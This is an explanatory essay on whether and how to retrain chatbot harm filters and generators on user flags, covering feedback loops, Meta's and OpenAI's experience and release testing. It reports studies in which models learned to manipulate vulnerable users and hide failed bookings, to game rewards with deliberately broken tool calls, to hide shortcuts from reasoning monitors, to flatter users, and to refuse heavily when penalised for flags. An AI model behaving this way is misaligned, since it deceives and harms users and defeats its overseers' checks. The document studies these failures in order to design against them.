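Most filters block everything above a threshold, which breaks the assumption that small changes in the score have small effects. Suppose users flag 10% of a content type when they can see it, the filter blocks it at scores of 0.05 or higher, and the provider records blocked outputs as unflagged. At a score of 0.10, the filter blocks everything and users flag nothing, so the next score is zero. The filter then passes everything, users flag 10% of it, and the score returns to 0.10. No score is stable, because the graph of flag rate against score jumps over the diagonal, where the two are equal, instead of crossing it. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar example to show that retraining can alternate forever.

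Farina and Perdomo prove, without any assumption about how people respond, that a suitable learning method, such as retraining on all past data, produces a sequence of models that is stable as a group. The provider keeps these models and picks one at random for each decision. On average over the data this mixture produces, no single model would have had a noticeably lower error. The result also covers populations with memory, but there it applies to the sequence of models instead of the random mixture.

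In the example, retraining on all past data would bring the scores close to 0.05, and the mixture would block the content about half the time. The provider would no longer have reason to replace the mixture, but one user could get an answer that is blocked for another who asked the same question. That may be acceptable for a borderline joke, but not for advice about a fatal dose. Like other stable models, the mixture predicts what users will flag and can be wrong about harm.

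*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* mentions another approach, Performative Risk Control, which adjusts a threshold so that a chosen measure of risk stays under control throughout retraining. For a harm filter, that measure would need to come from audit samples, because otherwise the provider would only be controlling errors in predicting users' flags.

A complete block also breaks Hardt's assumption that every content type keeps appearing in the data. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining only on cases above a threshold can end as far from the true stable model as the range of models allows, even if people do not react to the model. Their correction uses a worst-case estimate for each missing label, based on a known range for that label. Retraining stays closer to the true stable model when these ranges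 are narrower.

#### Deep networks

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem assumes that a model's error is strongly convex in its weights. This is generally not true of deep neural networks, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hardt's main calculation avoids this problem by working with scores instead of weights, but it assumes that every retraining finds the best possible score for each content type. A real network with limited data may not find those scores.

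Networks also share weights between subjects, so flags about fasting may change the scores for eating disorders. Hardt's more general version allows for this by replacing *b* with a matrix of coefficients. If there are two content types, each with a coefficient of 0.6 on its own score and 0.5 on the other's, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is 1.1, so retraining does not converge. A provider that tested either type alone would estimate 0.6, which appears safe. Providers should therefore look for related topics whose scores rise together, even when each seems stable alone.

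#### Delay

The simple model assumes that each filter learns from flags on the filter just before it. A waiting period before training, which helps investigators find false reports, breaks this assumption. If the flags arrive one round late, the scores in the blocking example are 0.20, 0.20, 0.04, 0.04, 0.168 and 0.168. They approach the same end point, but each swing lasts twice as long. The usual estimate of *b* also fails, because the first two scores are identical and the calculation would divide by zero. Engineers have to match each filter with the flags that users filed while it was running, which requires recording the filter's version with every flag.

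## Deciding whether flags should train the generator

Retraining the generator changes the responses themselves, while retraining a filter changes only which responses users see. A retrained generator can therefore lower its flag rate by doing less harm, by refusing more requests, or by making harm harder to notice. The number of flags isn't enough to tell which of these has happened.

The table applies the flag rates from the earlier chatbot example, 2% for harmful responses and 0.05% for harmless ones, to three changes in the generator. It assumes a million responses a day and that nobody flags a refusal as harmful.

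| Change to the generator | Harmful responses | Harmless answers lost | Flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 695 |
| Writes half as many harmful responses | 5,000 | 0 | 598 |
| Writes harm that users notice half as often | 10,000 | 0 | 595 |
| Refuses half of all requests at random | 5,000 | 495,000 | 348 |

Training that rewards a low flag rate would slightly prefer concealing harm to halving it, and would prefer mass refusal to either.

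A generator trained only on harm flags would probably refuse too often, and one trained only on thumbs ratings would probably refuse too rarely, because users tend to dislike being refused. In ChatGPT, a harm report starts as a thumbs-down, so a pipeline that ignores the user's stated reason would mix harm reports with ordinary ratings.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has seen similar evasion in a model it trains on signals from real use. According to Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer*, engineers originally discarded training examples in which the model incorrectly called a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a low score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. A chatbot provider can't count every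 refusal as a failure, because many refusals are correct.

### Learning to please simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a generator trains repeatedly on users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model answered users simulated by another language model, which gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the next version with KTO, the method used in most of the poisoning experiments described earlier, repeating this until the ratings stopped improving.

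They built four settings in which a harmful response could earn a better rating than a good one.

| Setting | What the simulated users liked | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them, and even advise them how to do it |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed, which they couldn't see | To report a successful booking, steer them away from booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
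| Advice | The experience of trying something harmful, such as smoking, if the model's advice led them to it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because the model could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its responses, and the best-rated behaviour often contradicted its safety training.

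In a further experiment in the therapy setting, only 2% of the users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The prompts included background on each user, and the model learned to use it to encourage the gameable users' harmful plans while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the background did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

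Flags would rarely reveal this pattern, because the users who receive the harmful advice like it and the other 98% have nothing to report. An audit of 1,000 random conversations would include only about 20 with gameable users. If half of those contained harmful encouragement, the overall rate would be 1%, which reviewers might accept unless they noticed that all of it went to the same kind of user.

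#### Remedies that fell short

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). The model therefore looked safer than it was. Even without the safety examples, training on ratings often left these scores unchanged, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

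They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, check each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but none of the versions they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the checker removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, checking stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The checker often missed this subtler behaviour.

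Reading the model's written reasoning may not be enough for a provider to catch such behaviour. When the researchers had a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even though its reasoning had never been rated.

Penalising suspicious reasoning could make matters worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of actual shortcuts rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

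#### What the simulation leaves open

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often real users would reward it. A real user who finds at the airport that their booking doesn't exist will complain, but the simulated conversations ended before that point. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real users give exploitable feedback, but they tested small minorities only in the therapy setting.

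The researchers found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current systems. A stronger model might follow its safety training more reliably, or it might be better at working out which users to exploit. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. But when they trained on conversations of up to ten turns, the training was unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with training on one or two turns.

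Some evidence from real people supports the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human evaluators' feedback taught models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. The evaluators were judging answers for the researchers rather than using a chatbot for their own purposes. Meta's trials are closer to ordinary use.

### Meta's trial with heart reactions

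Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a response they like. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses would receive one. Only about 0.1% of responses did, so they raised the share of hearted responses to 10% of the reward model's million training examples. They treated every response without a heart as a negative example, much as a provider might treat every unflagged response as harmless.

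They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, each measured by a separate reward model based on expert annotators' judgments. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
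|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller increase in hearts, about 97 per million responses, is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 187. The larger increase is well established, but much of the change in the responses was in tone. They became more cheerful, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts therefore learned to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in several responses in a row, using phrases such as "bye,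 sending love!"

The reward model also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues tried removing unsafe examples from its training data, but this helped only slightly. They relied on the separate safety score to counteract the bias. The safety results suggest it only partly did, although tripling the weight on hearts did not increase violations further.

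#### The case for learning from users

Han and colleagues still consider users' reactions worth using. Developers usually train chatbots on the judgments of paid experts who follow written guidelines, and these experts may not want what ordinary users want. Users' reactions come from the people the system is meant to serve, and there are more of them than any annotation team could produce.

The researchers also offer evidence that hearts measure something useful. People who gave hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher in their first-day conversations had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in their second week. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more inclined both to give hearts and to return.

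Han and colleagues argue more convincingly that the reward model can predict how users will react to a new generator. Across ten generator versions that had not been trained on hearts, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often live users gave hearts. They recommend using such scores, alongside separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide whether to release a model.

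A similar model might be able to predict harm flags, which appear on about 0.07% of responses in the invented example, nearly as often as hearts. But it could still be poor at identifying harmful responses, just as the heart model predicted hearts well but was poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

### Why Meta stopped rewarding reactions directly

In March 2026, Meta described a more cautious approach for the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 successive versions of the underlying model, developed mainly to increase engagement. The researchers tried predicting several user signals, including hearts, thumbs ratings and whether someone continued the conversation, but concluded that four biases made these predictions unsuitable as direct rewards.

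One problem was that feedback came late. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the concrete answer that followed, so the reward favoured long answers over useful questions. People also tended to give a thumbs-up as they said thank you or good night, which biased the reward towards the ends of conversations. This rewarded flattery, the fault for which OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

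The balance of positive and negative reactions also varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the response. Finally, the reward models gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest response.

All four problems could affect harm flags. Someone may follow a dangerous diet for several days before reporting it, and by then the latest response is about something else. A user who is already angry may flag the next response whatever it contains. The difference between types of conversation is probably the most serious problem. If users flag medical answers more often than recipes, a reward model can learn to penalize medicine as a topic, and the generator can then score higher by avoiding it.

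Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of the twelfth version. A reward model based on user conversations scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, based on conversations with Meta's own testers, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, the number of people engaging hardly changed and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. The generator had learned to exploit errors in the first reward model. It isn't clear from the report how much of this came from user reactions and how much from annotators' judgments of user conversations.

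Meta now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning. It uses user signals only as additional scores when choosing training examples. A model writes several candidate responses to each real prompt, reward models rank them, and the best response enters the training set if its score is high enough. The ranking still rests mainly on trained annotators' preferences. Only two user signals, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user will continue the conversation, proved reliable enough to contribute.

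This experience is relevant to harm flags even though the characters' main goal was engagement. Thumbs-ups and hearts should measure users' enjoyment better than they measure harm, yet Meta found them unreliable as direct rewards even for that purpose. Meta handles harm reports in the same product differently. A user's report about a character can go to a human reviewer, and Nie and colleagues do not describe using these reports as a reward.

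### Five ways to use flags on the generator

A provider can choose how closely to tie the generator's training to users' flags, and the options below run from loosest to tightest. Meta's two trials and the experiment by Williams and colleagues all used signs of approval or general satisfaction, so they are only indirect evidence about harm flags.

#### Finding problems

In the loosest arrangement, staff use flags to decide what to investigate, but the flags never enter the generator's training data. If a reviewer confirms that the chatbot recommended ten days without food, staff can ask it many similar questions to find out how widespread the problem is, then write better answers for training. Similarly, Google has reviewers write improved responses, and Meta uses reports to decide which characters people review.

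When no score depends on users' flags, training does not reward the generator for concealing harm. False reports waste reviewers' time but do not directly change the model. However, staff must work on each problem separately, and they need to audit samples of outputs to find harm that users don't report.

#### Testing a new version

A provider can also compare how often users flag outputs from the old and new generators, without training on the result. These flags come from the people affected, and the comparison can reveal a problem that the provider's own tests missed.

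The measurement needs a lot of data. In the opening example, halving harmful responses removes about 97 flags per million responses. With a million responses from each version, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 70 flags. With 100,000 from each, the expected difference would be about 10 flags and the margin about 22, so the provider would probably miss the improvement.

A fall in flags is good news only if refusals have not risen and blind reviewers also find less harm. The provider should avoid making staff compete to lower the flag rate. If engineers try dozens of versions and always keep the one with the fewest flags, they are optimising the generator for flags even though no flag enters its training data.

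#### Choosing between candidate responses

A provider could follow Meta's current method by having the generator write several responses to each prompt, ranking them by helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of a flag, and training the next version on the highest-ranked ones. It could use the flag score only to break ties between responses that score about equally on helpfulness and safety.

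This limits the damage a bad score can do in one round, because the score can only select from responses the generator already writes. But the damage can accumulate over several rounds. Suppose 1% of responses contain subtle manipulation that always ranks first, and the generator writes four candidates per prompt. The chance that at least one candidate contains it, and is therefore selected, is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If each new generator reproduces the share in the responses it was trained on, that share rises to 14.9% after the second round and 47.4% after the third.

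Selection and direct reward therefore differ partly in degree. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four candidates, but they gave hearts a fixed share of the reward. Their results suggest that even a modest weight can change a model's behaviour. A provider that uses flags this way should watch for traits that become more common each round, as Meta does with emojis and stock phrases.

#### Building preference data

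Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. A confirmed flag can supply the worse one. For the fasting question, the better response might explain why ten days without food is dangerous and suggest a safer way to lose weight. The generator can learn what made the flagged response harmful if both responses answer the question, but it will learn to avoid the subject if the better response is always a refusal.

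The main advantage of review is that a reviewer decides which response is better. Williams and colleagues note that a generator normally knows nothing about the individual annotator who will judge it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses as it can to a user's. It can still learn to exploit mistakes that most reviewers make. Review also helps keep out deliberately poisoned ratings, provided reviewers don't accept them too readily.

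Meta's experience suggests that a provider doesn't need three reviewers for every training pair. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on pairs labelled by one annotator and on pairs where three annotators agreed. Both kinds of training data raised accuracy from about 67% to between 71% and 73% on a test set with unanimous labels. On a test set with one label per pair, the measured improvement was at most 2.4 points, because errors in the labels obscured it. Agreement between annotators therefore mattered more for testing than for training. But the annotators judged how engaging responses were, and Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

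Williams and colleagues ran the closest test of using harm labels as negative examples. In one version of their checking method, they trained the generator to avoid the conversations that the checker had judged harmful, instead of just discarding them. This helped somewhat but did not reliably solve the problem, because users' ratings still rewarded manipulation elsewhere in the data. It is therefore safer to replace raw feedback with corrected pairs than to keep the raw feedback and rely on corrected pairs to counteract it.

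#### Rewarding a low chance of flags

Flags are most tightly linked to the generator when a reward model predicts the chance that a user will flag a response, and training penalizes the generator in proportion. This can influence every kind of response, including those no reviewer has seen, and can respond quickly to new complaints. It also gives users the most direct influence over the generator, which is the strongest point in Han and colleagues' case.

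The hard part is choosing how heavily to penalise flags. Suppose the generator can give a careful answer, a dangerous one or a refusal. Its total reward is a helpfulness score minus *w* times the predicted chance of a flag. The table gives invented scores for two subjects.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Chance of a flag: fasting | Chance of a flag: vaccines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful answer | 0.6 | 1% | 5% |
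| Dangerous answer | 0.7 | 3% | 5.5% |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

For questions about fasting, the careful answer earns the highest reward when *w* is between 5 and 40. For questions about vaccines, where many users flag accurate advice, the careful answer never earns the highest reward. The dangerous answer does when *w* is below about 9, and the refusal does above that. Setting *w* to 10 would therefore train the generator to answer questions about fasting carefully but refuse questions about vaccines.

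Reviewing the flags before training the reward model would reduce this problem, because reviewers would reject most of the flags on accurate vaccine advice. Han and colleagues suggest another safeguard for hearts, which is to count the user signal only for responses that already have a high helpfulness score. In the example, a minimum score of 0.5 would rule out the refusal, but the dangerous answer on vaccines would still win until *w* exceeded 20. The provider would also need a way to exempt requests that the generator should refuse from the minimum.

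A provider should first use harm flags to find problems and test new versions, then build preference pairs from the flags that reviewers confirm. Using predicted flags to rank candidate responses is harder to justify until the provider has compared the predictions with blind reviewers' verdicts on the same responses. Using flags directly as a reward would need stronger evidence, from a trial in which audited harm fell along with flags, without a rise in wrongful refusals or in harm to small groups of users.

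## Testing, releasing and reversing a retrained system

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than on harm reports, but a provider that retrains on harm reports could easily rely on the same kinds of tests that missed this fault.

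### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which score its responses to prepared prompts. It also did well in an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

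Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impression against favourable numbers, and it released the model on the basis of the numbers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that people in the trial preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

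OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and users' complaints had convinced staff that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account of these decisions is reliable enough, since it describes the company's own mistakes. The cause of the sycophancy is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had limited sycophancy. It adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are firmer, reporting that staff found they had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

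Neither OpenAI nor the reporters describe a comparison with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs signal, which would settle whether OpenAI's explanation is right. The explanation is plausible, because Meta's trial isolated a similar signal, heart reactions, and training on it changed the model's tone considerably.

Whatever the exact cause, the A/B test was badly suited to finding the fault. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a trial that measures ratings will then show an improvement. A provider that used flags both to train a filter and to test it would have the same problem. At least one test has to use judgments from a source other than the one used for training.

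### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some versions early.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In a random sample of live responses from early trials, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, but OpenAI does not specify whether the same grader was used for the tests and the reward. If so, the model could have learned to exploit the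 grader's mistakes, and the tests would have missed it.

OpenAI continued to learn from users. It continuously trains the router that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a question, using signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. Its announcement, quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum, said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Users' complaints prompted this change, but OpenAI checked it with a separate test, which is safer than relying on users' approval for both.

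It is unclear from these statements whether OpenAI still uses thumbs ratings as a reward. In April 2025, it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead of short-term feedback. That may help, but the faulty version had also done well on daily return visits, so a longer-term signal can have the same bias as short-term feedback.

### A test set that flags cannot change

Bursztein's advice, which draws on Google's work against spam and other abuse, covers much of what a provider needs before and after a release: a fixed test set, a silent comparison of the old and new classifiers, a trial on part of the traffic, and a tested plan for incidents. The problems described in earlier sections suggest adding human review of the decisions that changed and a limit on how much can change in one round.

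The *fixed test set* comes first because it takes little effort to run. Bursztein calls it a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal content that a classifier must judge accurately before launch. For a harm filter, reviewers should label the examples independently, and none should come from users' flags. The set should include harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, such as medical advice about fasting. It should also cover speech in minority dialects and topics that a campaign might target.

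The new filter should have to pass the test on each of these parts separately. If the test set has 10,000 examples and 100 of them are in one dialect, a filter that wrongly blocks all 100 can still score 99% overall. Each part also needs enough examples, because even if a filter wrongly blocks none of 300 harmless responses on a topic, its true error rate there could be as high as about 1%.

A test set becomes less reliable if engineers use it too often. Suppose they train 20 filters that all wrongly block 5% of harmless responses, and test each on the same 300 examples. If the filters' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to block under 3%, just by luck. Real filters trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but it is still worth keeping part of the set unused until engineers have chosen their final candidate.

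A test can also become too easy. OpenAI's recent models correctly handle nearly all the requests in its older test for disallowed content, so the test no longer shows which models are safer. The GPT-5 system card therefore adds harder conversations that resemble live traffic. On these, GPT-5's main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI released it anyway and promised improvements. It explained that another of its models scored similarly in the first category and that the violations in the second were of low severity. That may have been reasonable, but a provider is less likely to talk itself into a release if it decides beforehand which failures will prevent one.

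A fixed test set covers only the problems that someone thought to include. In April 2025, OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release tests did not measure it. Checking that each principle had a test would have exposed the gap.

### Comparing old and new decisions

The next step is what Bursztein calls a *dark launch*. The new filter classifies the same traffic as the old one, but only the old filter's results affect what users see.

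Suppose engineers run the old and new filters on 100,000 responses. The old one blocks 1,000 and the new one blocks 1,600. The new filter blocks 700 responses that the old one passed, and passes 100 that the old one blocked. Reviewers who don't know either filter's decision judge a random 200 of the newly blocked responses and all 100 newly passed ones.

| Decision that changed | Responses | Reviewed | Judged harmful | Estimated harmful | Estimated harmless |
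|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Newly blocked | 700 | 200 | 60 | 210 | 490 |
| Newly passed | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

The new filter catches 210 harmful responses that the old one missed but lets through 20 that the old one caught, for a net gain of 190. It also blocks 490 harmless responses that the old one allowed and allows 80 that the old one blocked, so it blocks 410 more harmless responses overall. The figure of 210 is an estimate, because reviewers saw only 200 of the 700 newly blocked responses, and the true number could plausibly be from about 170 to 250.

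Whether this is an improvement depends on the subject. Losing about two harmless answers for each additional harmful one caught could be acceptable when the harmful answers are instructions for making explosives, but hardly when they are crude jokes.

The new filter may also be stricter without being any better at recognising harm. To check, engineers can lower the old filter's threshold until it also blocks 1,600 responses. If the 600 additional blocks consist of 200 harmful responses and 400 harmless ones, the old filter does slightly better than the new one, and changing the threshold would have achieved at least as much as retraining.

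Reviewers should then sort the wrongful blocks by topic. In the sample, 140 of the newly blocked responses were harmless. If 98 of those were about vaccines, the full 700 newly blocked responses would include about 343 harmless ones about vaccines. If vaccines account for 1% of traffic, or 1,000 responses, the new filter would wrongly block about a third of the chatbot's responses about them. The provider should then suspect a campaign.

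To test whether the recent flags about vaccines caused the wrongful blocks, engineers can train another version without those flags. If the blocks disappear, the flags caused them, and the provider should not train on those flags, whether or not anyone coordinated them.

The comparison covers only the decisions that changed. Both filters passed the same 98,300 responses and blocked the same 900, and the comparison doesn't reveal any mistakes they share on these. Finding those mistakes still requires an audit sample.

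#### Replaying conversations for a new generator

A new generator writes different responses, so engineers can't just compare two decisions on the same text. In June 2026, OpenAI described a substitute called Deployment Simulation. Researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's response and have the candidate model write a new one. They search the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of failure and estimate how often each kind would occur. After release, they make the same measurements on live traffic.

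*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper on the method, explains that ordinary safety tests cannot supply these rates because developers choose difficult or adversarial prompts for them. Failures on such prompts show how a model handles hard cases, but not how often it fails in normal use. Real conversations also give the candidate model fewer clues that it is being tested.

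OpenAI tried the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at any live data. Their post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, among types of misbehaviour whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time.

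This is strong evidence that replay can reveal large changes before users meet them. But the earlier part of each replayed conversation comes from the old model, which is a particular limitation when retraining on feedback. A replay could show that a new model flatters someone in its next response, but not how that person would behave after three weeks of flattery or whether they would stop reporting problems.

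### Releasing in small steps

A silent run can't show how users will respond to the new filter, because it doesn't change what they see. The provider therefore needs to release the filter to a small random share of users, say 1%. If the chatbot writes a million responses a day, the filter in the example would wrongly block about 41 more harmless responses a day in that group, compared with 4,100 if it were released to everyone.

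OpenAI's trial shows that the value of a small release depends on what the provider measures. Flags, ratings and return visits help show how people react, but the decision to expand the release should depend mainly on blind review of outputs from both groups. A small release also lets the provider estimate the feedback coefficient.

The trial should last long enough for people to get used to the change. People may complain about the first unexpected refusal but give up by the fifth, so the same filter could draw many complaints in a one-day trial and few in a one-month trial.

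#### Limiting the change in each round

A provider can require a senior reviewer's approval for any new version that exceeds set limits. For instance, it might require approval if more than 0.5% of all decisions change, or if any topic's block rate rises by more than half. The filter in the example changed 800 of 100,000 decisions, or 0.8%, so it would need approval.

These limits give staff time to notice a mistake, but patient attackers can work within them. If a topic's block rate starts at 0.1% and rises by half every round, it reaches almost 6% after ten rounds without exceeding the limits. The provider should therefore also compare each new filter with a much older one, such as the version from a year ago.

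A strict limit on how much retraining can change a system can also delay a necessary correction. For example, a filter that wrongly blocks every answer about fasting should change substantially at once. Requiring approval for large changes, instead of forbidding them, makes such corrections possible.

### Going back to an earlier version

Bursztein advises companies to develop and test a recovery process before they need it, including controls to delay or halt processing while engineers fix a classifier, and a list of people to call. OpenAI's experience suggests also preparing a quick partial remedy. The company was able to change its system prompt within hours of deciding to act, while the full rollback took another day. For a filter, the quick remedy might be to restore the old threshold on one topic.

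Staff should rehearse the rollback with the real system. They might discover that an old filter no longer works with the current generator, or that nobody on duty at the weekend has permission to switch versions.

Which version the provider goes back to also matters. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to an update from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of the versions its chief executive later described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The version in use before a problem became obvious may have a milder form of the same fault. Providers should keep several old versions with their audit results, and choose the most recent one that did well in an audit for the problem at hand.

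OpenAI faced that trade-off partly because each update combined many changes. A provider that retrains on flags can make reversals easier by training two filters each time, one with the new flags and one without. If the new flags turn out to be bad, it can switch to the filter trained without them and keep every other improvement. Training a second filter takes little compute compared with training a second generator, which may be practical only for major updates.

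A faulty model influences what users see, flag and complain about, and the records from that period remain after engineers restore the old model. They will enter the next training set unless someone marks them. Engineers should exclude the affected records or have reviewers judge them again.

### What to watch after release

OpenAI's staff recognised the sycophancy within two days of the full release, partly because of user feedback. People in the A/B test had liked the model, but some of ChatGPT's most vocal users immediately complained about unearned flattery. Written complaints from a minority helped staff notice a fault that did not show in the average ratings. A provider should therefore have someone read a sample of complaints after every release, as well as tracking the totals.

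The table lists the main measurements and what different patterns suggest. Each pattern has other possible causes, so the last column gives a way to check.

| Measurement | Pattern | Likely explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Falls, while audited harm stays level | Users report less, or the harm is harder to notice | See whether the reporting form changed and whether long-time users flag less |
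| Flag rate | Jumps on one topic | A campaign, a news story or a real fault | Review a random sample of the flags |
| Audited harm rate | Rises, while flags stay level | A harm that users don't recognise, or one they asked for | Look for a common topic or type of user |
| Wrongful blocks by group | Rise for one group | The filter has learned other users' dislike of the group's speech | Ask members of the group to judge the blocked text |
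| Wrongful blocks by topic | Rise on one topic | False flags, or too few harmless examples | Retrain without the topic's flags |
| Appeals | Increase, and more of them succeed | The filter is too strict | Compare the appealed blocks with a random sample |
| Appeals | Decrease, while audited wrongful blocks stay level | Users have given up appealing | Ask some blocked users why they did not appeal |
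| Block rate in successive versions | Alternates between high and low | Each version overcorrects for the one before | See how the training data records blocked responses |

The flag rate is the easiest of these to measure but also the easiest to misread, because it can fall further when users become less willing to report than when the system stops producing harmful responses. The first invented chatbot received 695 flags per million responses, 200 of them for harmful responses. If the provider replaced every harmful response with a harmless one, users would still file 500 flags, a fall of 28%. If users instead became 30% less willing to report anything, the number would fall to about 487 with no reduction in harm.

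The audited harm rate doesn't have this weakness, but it is slow to reveal a change. If 1% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten harmful ones, but the number will often vary between four and 16 by chance. A rise to 1.5% could easily go unnoticed for a week or two. Users' flags can reveal a problem sooner, so a provider needs them as an early warning but should not use them to declare success.

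Monitoring must also cover harms the provider did not expect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. In March, a month before the update, company leaders had begun receiving puzzling emails about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI later measured such problems more systematically. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65–80%. The experts gave OpenAI a way to judge responses that did not depend on whether distressed users had liked them.

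### How often to retrain

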